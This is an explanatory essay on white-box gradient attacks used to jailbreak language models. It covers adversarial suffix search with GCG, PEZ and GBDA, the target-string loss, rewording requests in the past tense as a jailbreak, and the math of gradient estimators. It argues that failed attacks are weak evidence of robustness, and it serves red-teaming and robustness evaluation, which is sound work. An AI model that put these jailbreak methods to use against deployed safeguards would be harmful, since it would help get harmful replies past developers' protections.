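# Gradient estimator bias and the evidence from failed white-box attacks on language models

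## Gradient attacks on language models and the inference from their failure

In a white-box attack on a language model, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. The usual aim is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Developers and outside researchers run such attacks as red-teaming, since full access should expose weaknesses that attackers without it would miss. When an attack fails, they often report that the model, or the defense around it, is robust. Such reports have a poor record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

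A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack is good, and gradient attacks on text face a difficulty that attacks on images don't. A gradient describes the effect of small continuous changes, but text changes one whole symbol at a time. Every gradient attack on text therefore has to compute its gradient from a continuous substitute for the text, and a poor substitute can make the attack fail even on a model with no protection.

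### Tokens, suffixes and the loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. To write a reply, a language model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, picks one, and repeats the process.

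The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers it looks up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. This lookup is equivalent to multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that the multiplication also works for a vector with 0.7 at one position and 0.3 at another. The result is a weighted average of two embeddings, which the model can process like any other input even though no text corresponds to it.

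In the standard attack, the attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short run of freely chosen tokens, after it. A chat system wraps the user's message in further tokens that the attacker does not control, including a marker that opens the model's turn, so these tokens separate the suffix from the model's output. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found attacks much harder in this setting than in that of earlier work, where the attacker chose the tokens right before the output.

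The search also needs a number to minimize, and harmfulness has no formula. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a stand-in: the probability that the model begins its reply with a chosen target string, normally a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. A model that has started to comply tends to carry on. The restatement matters because a bare word of agreement could come from a suffix that simply changes the subject. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the full input of $n$ tokens and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ for the target. The token-forcing loss is then

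$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(y_{1:H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x_{1:n}, y_{1:i-1}),$$

and the attacker looks for the suffix tokens that make it smallest. If a model gives each token of a ten-token target a probability of 0.9, the whole target has probability 0.35 and the loss is about 1.05. The computation takes a single pass through the model, with no need to generate a reply. Attack papers still use this loss: *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) averages it over a set of training requests, and *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as the objective of a representative attack.

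A suffix with a low loss may still fail to jailbreak the model, so after the search the researcher tests the finished suffix by letting the model reply in full and passing the reply to a judge. The judge may be a person, a string-matching rule or, most often now, another language model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a reply that the judge counts as compliant.

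### Why the gradient needs a substitute

Gradient attacks are easier with image inputs than with text. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats. In their 2023 experiments, Carlini and colleagues used this method on four chat systems that accept images and forced toxic output every time, within 500 steps. Their best text attack on Vicuna, an open chat model, succeeded 8% of the time. The discreteness of text may not explain the whole difference, since an image also gives the attacker far more numbers to adjust than a few dozen tokens do.

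An attack cannot try every suffix, because 20 positions and 32,000 tokens give $32{,}000^{20}$ possibilities, about $1.3 \times 10^{90}$. Zou and colleagues' search tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, which is roughly one in every $5 \times 10^{84}$ possible suffixes. An attack on that scale depends on good guidance about which candidates to test.

The loss has no derivative with respect to a discrete choice of token, so an attacker can't follow its gradient in the usual way. Only real tokens are allowed, and a token can't be changed slightly the way a shade of gray can. The loss does have a gradient with respect to a one-hot vector, because of the multiplication described above. But that gradient describes an infinitesimal step toward a mixture of tokens, while a swap is a full step to a different token.

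Researchers have responded to the problem in three ways:

- Straight-through attacks run the model on real tokens and then compute the update as if the rounding to those tokens had not happened; PEZ, from Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, is the usual example.
- Relaxed attacks, such as the GBDA method of Guo and colleagues, optimize weighted mixtures of tokens by gradient descent and convert them to real tokens during or after the search.
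- Discrete search evaluates the true loss on real token strings and keeps the best, with gradients (if it uses them at all) only proposing which swaps to try; the standard version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, from Zou and colleagues.

Any of these substitutes can be biased, meaning wrong on average in a way that more samples do not repair.

### What "robust" means

Robustness makes sense only relative to a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In a suffix attack, the attacker might want a compliant reply to a harmful request, have access to the full weights, and be able to add 20 tokens. These choices determine which inputs are permitted. A model is robust under the threat model if no permitted input elicits the behavior the attacker wants.

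A claim that a model is robust covers every input the threat model allows, including inputs nobody has tried. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires a strong defense to withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones. A failed attack shows only that one search found no successful input among those it tried.

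*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the difference mathematically. Let $L(\theta)$ be the true adversarial risk of a model with parameters $\theta$, which is the average, over test cases, of the highest loss that any permitted input can cause. Let $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ be the risk that a particular attack $f$ achieves. Since $f$ can only produce permitted inputs, $\hat{L}(\theta, f) \le L(\theta)$. Uesato and colleagues call $L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$ the model's obscurity to the attack. It can be very large, as with PixelDefend, a defense for image classifiers that kept 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation and less than 10% under their attack.

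An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the true risk, and a single success is enough to refute robustness. An upper bound requires certification, a mathematical proof that covers every permitted input, but in practice evaluators have little besides attacks. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that most certification methods already struggled with large image datasets, and that the size of language models and the complexity of text make certification harder.

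The choice of permitted inputs is also less natural for text than for images. Image researchers usually limit how much each pixel may change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that jailbreaks have no comparable bound, because a harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the input was. Evaluators end up with a set of inputs that suits their search method, and even a proof of robustness to all 20-token suffixes would not cover most ways to write a prompt. Schwinn and colleagues cite an attack that no suffix search would have found, in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of 2024.

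### The inference from a null result

A null result is an attack run that finds no jailbreak. The reasoning that turns it into evidence of robustness goes like this:

1. If a jailbreak existed within the threat model, this attack would probably have found it.
2. The attack found none.
3. So there is probably none.

People reason this way when they search a small drawer for a lost key, don't find it, and conclude that it isn't there, and they are usually right. The conclusion also depends on how likely it was that a jailbreak existed before anyone looked for one, but most of the problems are in the premises.

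Premise 2 depends on the judge's verdicts. Rando and colleagues describe a defense that filters replies with a classifier much like the judge itself. Such a defense can score almost perfectly because the filter removes the replies the judge would flag, and harmful replies that both miss aren't counted. More commonly, judges make the opposite error and count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. That error inflates the measured success rate and can't make a successful attack look like a failed one.

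Premise 1 is a claim about the attack's detection rate, the probability that it finds a jailbreak when one exists within the threat model. Uesato and colleagues recommend asking whether the evaluation would detect bad inputs if the model had them. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found that their text attacks mostly failed on Vicuna, which meant either that the model was robust or that the attacks were too weak to tell. To check the attacks, they built tasks on GPT-2, a small, older model, using cases where brute force had already found a solution. The attacks missed the solution most of the time. Schwinn and colleagues note that automated text attacks typically fall well short of 100% success even on models with no defense, which is a simpler warning sign.

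A comparison by Zou and colleagues illustrates how wrong premise 1 can be. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests, with 20 adjustable tokens and 500 steps for every method. GCG succeeded on 56% of the requests, while GBDA and PEZ succeeded on none. The comparison was not quite even, because a GCG step takes more computation, but an evaluator who had run only GBDA and PEZ would have declared a vulnerable model safe. Discrete search can also miss vulnerabilities. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024) reports a relaxed attack that succeeded 26.5% of the time on a model trained to resist attacks, where earlier token-level methods, including GCG, had scored nearly zero.

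### What premise 1 takes for granted

For an attack to have a high detection rate, several conditions have to hold in the same run. Two concern the substitute for the gradient, and the others would matter even if the gradient were perfect. If there are five conditions and each holds 90% of the time given the rest, all five hold together only 59% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and a search can sometimes succeed even when one condition fails.

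A gradient attack needs a gradient that favors tokens that actually lower the loss. Nasr and colleagues still called gradient attacks on language models unreliable in late 2025, and attributed this to the size of the input space and the large, unpredictable effects of small changes in wording. Some defenses also distort the gradient without removing any adversarial inputs. Discrete search suffers less from a misleading gradient because it checks each proposed token swap against the true loss before accepting it.

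A relaxed attack succeeds only if its result survives conversion to tokens. The attack may reach a very low loss on a mixture of tokens that no real text reproduces. Guo and colleagues warn that real samples can fail even after the relaxed loss has fallen, so they draw several in the hope that one works. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) takes the same precaution with a newer attack, converting the optimized suffix to tokens and retesting it on the model. The rise in loss on conversion is called the discretization gap, and discrete search avoids it by evaluating only real text.

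*The search escapes local minima.* A suffix is a local minimum if swapping a single token can't improve it, even though a very different suffix would do far better. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 single swaps. Escaping the minimum may require changing two tokens at once, and there are about $1.9 \times 10^{11}$ ways to do that, roughly 300,000 times as many.

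The evidence is mixed on whether the loss matches the attacker's real goal. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, ranked 14 search methods by the token-forcing loss they reached and by the harmfulness of the replies they obtained, and the two rankings agreed closely (rank correlation 0.90). The loss is therefore a fair guide to which method is stronger, but it is a weaker guide to whether any single suffix will work, because low loss does not guarantee a jailbreak (*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, 2026). The choice of target string can also limit an attack. When Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the search method fixed and replaced the usual phrase of agreement with the reply of a jailbroken copy of the same model, median success on unseen requests rose by more than half.

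Inferring that a model is robust from a failed attack assumes that the attack had enough compute. Ben-Tov and Sharif capped each run at $3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, roughly the compute used by one original GCG run. That limit is sensible for comparing methods but low for certifying a model. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they would not consider a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs could overcome it in 24 hours.

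## Bias and variance in gradient estimators for discrete choices

Whether an attack's gradient favors tokens that lower the loss depends on how the attacker computes it. Machine-learning researchers faced this problem long before anyone attacked chat models, because some neural networks contain discrete parts, such as switches that are either on or off, and training these networks also requires a gradient. The researchers developed gradient estimators, which approximate a gradient that takes too much computation to calculate exactly. Attacks such as GBDA and PEZ use the same estimators, so they are subject to the same errors.

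Those errors are of two kinds. Bias is the difference between an estimator's average value and the true gradient, and variance is the scatter of single estimates around that average. If an attacker averages $N$ independent estimates, the expected squared error is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{N}.$$

More computation therefore reduces the variance term but not the bias term. An attack that fails because of bias may keep failing with a larger budget, and the larger budget makes the null result look more convincing.

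### The exact gradient and its cost

The loss does have a derivative with respect to the probabilities of a random choice of token. Suppose the attacker draws one suffix token at random from a vocabulary of $n$ tokens. Token $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

Write $I_i$ for the one-hot vector of token $i$ and $f$ for the loss as a function of that vector. The expected loss is

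$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \pi_i f(I_i).$$

The average loss $J$ changes smoothly with the scores, so it has an ordinary gradient. The attacker's goal is still to find the token with the lowest loss, because $J$ can't fall below that loss and approaches it as the probability of the best token approaches 1.

The derivative of the softmax is $\partial \pi_i / \partial \theta_k = \pi_i(\delta_{ik} - \pi_k)$, where $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise. Substituting it gives

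$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_k} = \pi_k \left( f(I_k) - J(\theta) \right).$$

Gradient descent on $J$ raises the score of every token whose loss is below the current average and lowers the scores of the others.

$J(\theta)$ contains the loss of every token in the vocabulary. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* that the exact gradient requires one evaluation of $f$ per option, and that each evaluation takes a lot of compute in deep learning. With Llama 2's vocabulary, a single step at a single position would take 32,000 passes through the model, enough for more than 60 steps of GCG at 512 candidates each. With several positions, the average runs over every combination of tokens, which is $K^L$ terms for $L$ positions and a vocabulary of $K$ (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026, *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion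 models*). The estimators below all use only one or a few random draws.

### REINFORCE

The oldest of the common estimators uses only the loss of the drawn token. Let $D$ be the one-hot vector of that token. REINFORCE multiplies its loss by the gradient of its log-probability:

$$\hat\nabla_{\text{REINFORCE}} = f(D)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_D.$$

The score-function estimator is unbiased. Token $i$ is drawn with probability $\pi_i$, and $\pi_i \nabla \log \pi_i = \nabla \pi_i$, so the average over draws is the exact gradient, $\sum_i f(I_i) \nabla \pi_i$. The method doesn't differentiate $f$, so it would work even on a model whose gradients the attacker couldn't see.

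The drawback of REINFORCE is its high variance. Each draw gives the loss of one token and no information about how any other token would have done. Adding 10 to the loss of every token leaves the true gradient unchanged but makes single estimates vary far more. Researchers therefore subtract a baseline, usually a running average of the loss, which reduces the variance and adds no bias if it doesn't depend on the current draw. A baseline is a simple control variate, a correction term with a known average that fluctuates together with the estimate. According to *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020), the variance of REINFORCE tends to be prohibitive without careful use of control variates.

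### Straight-through

A white-box attacker has more than the loss of the drawn token. One backward pass through the model also gives the slope of the loss in every direction from that token, a vector $g(D) = \partial f(D) / \partial D$ with one entry per vocabulary item. The straight-through estimator combines this vector with the derivative of the probabilities, as if the model had received the probabilities $\pi$ and not the drawn token:

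$$\hat\nabla_{\text{ST}} = C\, g(D), \qquad C = \frac{d\pi}{d\theta} = \mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^{\top}.$$

This takes one extra line of code. The forward pass uses the sampled token, and the backward pass skips the sampling step.

For years nobody could say what this recipe estimated. *MuProp*, a paper on training networks with random discrete units, called it "a biased but low-variance estimator" with a heuristic derivation (*MuProp* (2015)), and the 2020 paper on the Gumbel-softmax gradient still listed as a drawback that no one knew straight-through methods to be unbiased for any gradient. Liu and colleagues supplied an answer for the plain version above. Their derivation starts by rewriting the exact gradient in terms of differences between pairs of tokens:

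$$\nabla J = \sum_i \sum_j \pi_j \left( f(I_i) - f(I_j) \right) \frac{d\pi_i}{d\theta}.$$

This is legitimate because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0 and the added terms cancel. The next step replaces each true difference by a straight-line prediction from the slope at token $j$:

$$f(I_i) - f(I_j) \approx g(I_j) \cdot (I_i - I_j).$$

The part containing $g(I_j) \cdot I_j$ doesn't depend on $i$, so it cancels for the same reason as before. The remaining sum, $\sum_j \pi_j\, C\, g(I_j)$, is the average of the straight-through estimator over draws.

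The straight-through estimator is an unbiased estimate of a first-order approximation to the gradient. Its bias relative to the true gradient comes entirely from the straight-line predictions, and it is zero if the loss is linear between tokens. If the loss is fully linear, the slope is also the same at every token, so every draw gives the exact gradient. Gourevitch and colleagues extend the derivation to several independently drawn positions. Interactions between positions add variance, but the bias at each position still depends only on how the loss, averaged over the other positions, curves between tokens at that position.

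We have to measure how far a language model's loss departs from a straight line between two tokens. We have no general reason to expect the departure to be small, because the one-hot vectors of different tokens are never close to each other.

### Gumbel-softmax

The other main approach gives up real tokens during the search. It starts from a fact about random sampling: if you add independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to every score and take the token with the highest total, you draw each token with exactly its softmax probability. (A computer produces Gumbel noise as $-\log(-\log u)$, with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1.) Taking the highest total is a hard choice with no useful derivative, so the Gumbel-softmax method replaces it with a soft one:

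$$S_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left( \frac{\theta + G}{\tau} \right), \qquad \hat\nabla_{\text{GS}} = \frac{\partial f(S_\tau)}{\partial S_\tau} \cdot \frac{\partial S_\tau}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $G$ is the noise, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $S_\tau$ is a weighted mixture of tokens. The method works only if the loss is defined and differentiable on such mixtures, which is true of a language model's loss.

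The estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the average loss on mixtures, but biased for the gradient the attacker wants, which is that of the average loss on tokens. According to *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021), lower temperatures tend to reduce the bias but raise the variance.

At low temperature, most draws produce almost no gradient and a few produce much larger ones. For example, if two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, the mixture at $\tau = 1$ is 73% one token and 27% the other, and the derivative of its weights with respect to the scores is about 0.20. At $\tau = 0.1$ the mixture is 99.995% one token, which is almost real text, but the derivative falls to about 0.0005. In the few draws where the two scores nearly tie, the same change in temperature raises the derivative from about 0.25 to about 2.5.

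Gourevitch and colleagues note that the same problem affects any method that turns continuous noise into a discrete token, whether or not the noise is Gumbel. The output stays constant and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere even though the true gradient is not. Their own relaxation, REDGE, produces the token through a series of denoising steps, like an image generator. They prove that its derivative goes to zero with probability 1 as the relaxation approaches the discrete choice.

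Straight-through Gumbel-softmax is a hybrid. It runs the model on the real token with the highest noisy score and takes the backward derivative from the soft mixture:

$$\hat\nabla_{\text{STGS}} = \frac{\partial f(D)}{\partial D} \cdot \frac{\partial S_\tau}{\partial \theta}.$$

In straight-through Gumbel-softmax, the model receives a discrete choice rather than a mixture, so the temperature affects only the gradient. The gradient estimate is still biased. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this estimator worked best at temperatures of 1 or below, whereas plain straight-through worked best at 1 or above. They attribute the difference to the temperature controlling bias in the Gumbel version but only smoothing the estimate in the plain one.

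### ReinMax and higher orders

Once the bias of straight-through has a known source, a better approximation of the loss differences should reduce it. ReinMax, which Liu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, averages the slopes at both tokens:

$$f(I_i) - f(I_j) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left( g(I_i) + g(I_j) \right) \cdot (I_i - I_j).$$

ReinMax uses Heun's method, from the numerical solution of differential equations, which matches the true difference in loss to second order and is exact for any quadratic loss. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) describes the difference in loss between two tokens as the area under the slope curve that connects them. Straight-through approximates this area with a rectangle whose height is the slope at one end, while ReinMax uses a trapezoid whose sides are the slopes at both ends.

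One draw provides the slope at only one token, so ReinMax can't compute the trapezoid directly. It gets the right average by reweighting. In the form that Gourevitch and colleagues derive, for a single position,

$$\hat\nabla_{\text{RM}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ C + (D - \pi)(D - \pi)^{\top} \right] g(D).$$

The matrix $C$ is the covariance of the drawn token, and $(D-\pi)(D-\pi)^{\top}$ estimates it from a single draw. Half of ReinMax is therefore ordinary straight-through, and the other half multiplies the slope by this noisy estimate of $C$. Averaged over many draws, the second half contributes the slopes at the far ends of the swaps. It requires no extra passes through the model, but it adds variance.

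Wang and Bui considered Simpson's rule and a cubic fit as third-order alternatives. Simpson's rule requires the slope at the midpoint, an even mixture of two tokens, where the loss may not be meaningful. A cubic fit requires second derivatives, which are impractical for large networks. Wang and Bui also tried weighting the two end slopes unequally and found equal weights best, so they regard the trapezoid as the best practical choice when only the end slopes are available.

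He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, give a more general method for numerical random variables, such as counts. Their estimator, Fini, is exact for all polynomials up to a chosen degree and has the smallest weights of any estimator of its type with that property. For other smooth losses, the bias is at most proportional to the largest value of the lowest-order derivative that the method doesn't match. A loss that bends sharply between the variable's allowed values can therefore give even a high-order estimator a large bias. A higher order can also increase the variance. For Poisson counts, the variance of the fourth-order version grows without limit as the average count approaches zero.

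### A worked example with two tokens

Take a vocabulary of two tokens. Token A sits at $x = 0$ with loss 1, and token B sits at $x = 1$ with loss 0.5, so the attacker should choose B. Values of $x$ in between stand for mixtures, with weight $x$ on B. Suppose the loss on mixtures is

$$f(x) = 1 + x - 1.5x^2.$$

The curve rises from A to a peak of about 1.17 at $x = 1/3$ and then falls to 0.5 at B. Its slope is $1 - 3x$, which is $+1$ at A and $-2$ at B. The true change in loss from A to B is $-0.5$.

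Let $p$ be the current probability of B. Straight-through finds slope $-2$ with probability $p$ and slope $+1$ otherwise, so its average estimate of the difference is

$$p(-2) + (1-p)(1) = 1 - 3p.$$

This has the wrong sign whenever $p$ is below 1/3. An attack that starts at $p = 0.1$ nearly always draws A, where the gradient indicates that the loss rises toward B, so it lowers B's probability further and settles on A, the worse token. Drawing more samples at each step makes the attack more certain to move in the wrong direction. An attack that starts above 1/3 moves toward B, so the outcome depends on the starting point. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, nearly every token starts with a tiny probability.

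ReinMax averages the slopes at the two ends and gets $(1 - 2)/2 = -0.5$, the true value, at every $p$. The average is exact because the loss is quadratic.

If the curve is replaced by the straight line $f(x) = 1 - 0.5x$, token A still has loss 1 and token B 0.5. The slope is now $-0.5$ everywhere, so the straight-through estimator gives the exact gradient on every draw.

The following table gives the average and standard deviation of a single estimate of the gradient with respect to B's score, for both losses at $p = 0.1$. Each entry includes the factor $p(1-p) = 0.09$ from the softmax, so the true gradient is $0.09 \times (-0.5) = -0.045$.

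| Estimator | Curved loss, average | Curved loss, std. dev. | Straight loss, average | Straight loss, std. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −0.045 | 0 | −0.045 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | −0.045 | 0.165 | −0.045 | 0.165 |
| Straight-through | +0.063 | 0.081 | −0.045 | 0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | +0.011 | 0.075 | −0.052 | 0.040 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | +0.048 | 0.165 | −0.052 | 0.040 |
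| ReinMax | −0.045 | 0.285 | −0.045 | 0.060 |

On the curved loss, both Gumbel estimators also point away from the better token at this temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, their averages would approach −0.045, but their standard deviations would grow without bound. ReinMax has the right average but 3.5 times the scatter of straight-through. REINFORCE would need about 1,340 draws to reduce its standard error to a tenth of the true gradient. With only two tokens, a well-chosen baseline would remove REINFORCE's variance entirely, but a single baseline can't do this for a large vocabulary.

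The REINFORCE row is the same for both losses. It uses only the losses of real tokens, and those didn't change.

### Measured bias and variance

Researchers need the exact gradient to measure bias directly, so they can do this only on tiny problems. Liu and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. The code had four variables with eight options each, so they could compute the exact gradient by running through all 4,096 codes. They measured the cosine similarity between that gradient and each approximation, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. ReinMax was the most accurate throughout training. Its average training loss across six code sizes was 103.2, compared with 105.2 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 116.7 for plain straight-through.

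Wang and Bui measured variance on a code of the same size. Over 1,024 draws, the standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. They traced ReinMax's excess to its use of the drawn token in the weighting matrix. When they substituted the most probable token there, the standard deviation fell to 2.9, but the bias rose so much that the method stopped working. Their two successors to ReinMax reduce variance but add a little bias. ReinMax-Rao averages over Gumbel noise, and ReinMax-CV adds a control variate. ReinMax-Rao did best on the codes with 12 variables of 16 options and 8 variables of 64 options. On the 64-option code, its training loss was 100.2, against 101.1 for ReinMax. Wang and Bui infer from this that low variance matters more as problems grow, which is plausible, but they tried no vocabulary larger than 64 options.

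In *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026) define a family of estimators that covers many existing methods and derive the members with the least variance under explicit limits on bias. He and Wu compare the family's second-order member with ReinMax and observe that it has lower variance in its weights in theory but doesn't consistently beat ReinMax in practice. Their own method, Fini, had about one-fifth the gradient error, measured by standard deviation, of a tuned competitor on a problem with 512 Poisson counts. This result may not carry over to text, because tokens lack the natural order that counts have.

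Few results exist for vocabularies closer in size to a language model's, and they don't follow the same ranking. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) trained two networks to communicate about images in messages of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. They couldn't compute the exact gradient, so they tested whether a small step along the estimated direction changed the loss as a step along the true gradient would. After 400 updates, the straight-through Gumbel-softmax direction made an acute angle with the true gradient more than 99% of the time. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates to converge, though it did better when messages had only one symbol. Gumbel-softmax without the straight-through step lost up to 20% of its communication success when real symbols replaced mixtures of symbols.

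The 99% figure is encouraging, but even an angle of 89 degrees counts as acute. More importantly, the network that received the messages was learning at the same time and could adapt to the estimator's gradients. The autoencoders' decoders also train along with the codes. A jailbreak attack, by contrast, works on a frozen model that nobody has adjusted to make the attacker's estimator accurate.

Gourevitch and colleagues ran the test closest to an attack. They optimized probabilities over 576 image codes, each from a vocabulary of 16,384, to make the decoded picture match a written prompt. The networks that decoded and scored the picture stayed fixed. Plain straight-through did about as well as REDGE, and both did much better than ReinMax, which has the smaller bias in theory. On Sudoku puzzles, when the search started from a weak pretrained model that solved 1% of puzzles alone, REDGE solved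 89%, the best of the older methods solved around 85%, and straight-through did much worse. When the researchers optimized the grid directly, without the pretrained model, REDGE fell behind the best methods, which solved more than 90%.

The existing literature doesn't show which estimator will work best on a language model. The exact comparisons cover only a few thousand configurations, and the large-vocabulary experiments measure final performance, which depends on bias, variance and tuning together. Liu and colleagues found that even REINFORCE can beat ReinMax on simple problems with large batches.

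### Identical behavior, different gradients

In the two-token example, the curved and straight losses agree on both tokens, so no test on real inputs could tell them apart. Yet a straight-through search moves toward the worse token with one loss and toward the better token with the other. Gourevitch and colleagues note in a remark that the true gradient of the expected loss depends only on the values of $f$ at real tokens, while the estimators differentiate a continuous extension of $f$, and that extensions which agree on every token can have different gradients. They set the issue aside by treating the extension as part of the problem definition. That is reasonable for someone designing a network, who can choose the extension, but an attacker has to use the one the target model has.

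A better estimator doesn't remove the difficulty. Consider a third loss with the same values at A and B:

$$f(x) = 1 - 1.5x^2 + x^3.$$

This curve's slope is zero at both ends, so straight-through, straight-through Gumbel-softmax and ReinMax all return zero on every draw, even though B is better by 0.5. He and Wu prove that every estimator built only from slopes at allowed values has this problem. They use a loss that equals 1 at one allowed value, is flat there, and drops smoothly to 0 before it reaches any other. Its slope is zero at every allowed value, so these estimators must return zero, even though raising the probability of the value where the loss is 1 changes the expected loss. The same construction works around a one-hot vector. Pure Gumbel-softmax does pick up some signal from such a loss because it evaluates mixtures, but mixtures can also mislead it, as the first curve showed.

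We can give any full-sized language model the same property by adding a step that rounds its input to the nearest one-hot vector before the embedding lookup. Real text already consists of one-hot vectors, so this step doesn't change the model's reply to any prompt, and every jailbreak still works. But the gradient with respect to the input is now zero, so every attack that relies on that gradient alone fails.

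A white-box attacker would notice the rounding step in this crude example and delete it. But the same problem could arise without anyone intending to hide gradients. Ordinary training runs a language model only on real tokens, so the training loss doesn't directly constrain what the model does with mixtures of tokens. Two models could learn the same behavior on text and still differ on mixtures, with no single layer an attacker could delete to remove the difference.

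A stronger objection is that real networks are not arbitrary functions. Training adjusts the embedding table by gradient descent, similar tokens often end up with similar embeddings, and a gradient at one token may well carry useful information about others. If it never did, gradient attacks would not beat random guessing, and they sometimes do. The problem should therefore arise less often than it would for arbitrary functions, but only measurements on the model in question can show how much information the gradient carries, because the model's behavior on text doesn't determine it.

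Robustness, by contrast, depends only on how a model behaves on text. Two models that behave identically on every real string are equally robust, even if a gradient attack breaks one and fails on the other. Gradients alone therefore can't show whether a model is robust. A successful attack doesn't have this problem, because anyone can run the jailbreak it found on the real model and read the reply.

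A failed attack is more informative if it uses losses on real strings as well as gradients. REINFORCE uses such losses, but its gradient estimates have higher variance. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (Yang and Aamodt, 2025) combines the two kinds of information to train networks with low-precision parameters. Straight-through gradients, which take little compute, guide the search, and unbiased estimates computed from loss values reduce the bias. Discrete search on language models combines gradients and loss values in a similar way.

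## Straight-through attacks

PEZ, the best-known straight-through attack on text, also runs the model on real tokens, but it uses only the gradients, not the losses it computes, to choose its next step.

### How PEZ works

PEZ stores one continuous vector for each suffix position, of the same length as the model's token embeddings. Wen and colleagues start these vectors at the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens and then repeat four steps:

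1. Find the token embedding nearest to each continuous vector. Together these tokens form a real suffix.
2. Run the model on that suffix and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings of the real tokens.
4. Multiply the gradient by a learning rate and subtract it from the continuous vectors.

Write $e_t$ for the continuous vectors at step $t$, $\gamma$ for the learning rate and Proj for rounding to the nearest token embedding. Then

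$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \gamma\, \nabla L\big(\mathrm{Proj}(e_t)\big).$$

After the last step, PEZ rounds once more and returns the resulting tokens.

Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. PEZ replaces this zero with the identity, so the gradient passes straight through. The rule comes from research on networks with low-precision weights. *ProxQuant* (Bai, Wang and Liberty, 2018) shows that it is a "lazy" form of projected gradient descent, which rounds to compute the gradient but keeps the unrounded values. The continuous vectors therefore equal the starting point minus $\gamma$ times the sum of every gradient so far.

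### From prompt discovery to jailbreaks

Wen and colleagues built PEZ to discover prompts. Given a picture, it used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to search for a short text that an image generator could turn into a similar picture. On one set of web images, 8-token PEZ prompts gave a similarity of 0.697, compared with 0.707 for a specialized tool that used about 77 tokens and a large bank of keywords.

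The PEZ paper also reports a search for prompts that would help GPT-2 Large classify text. PEZ reached 77% accuracy on news topics, against 74–75% for two methods that round after every step and discard the rounding error. On two sentiment tasks, the three methods performed about equally. A continuous prompt, which did not have to be converted to text, reached 93% on the news task. The paper's closest result to red-teaming was a prompt that got around an image service's list of banned words.

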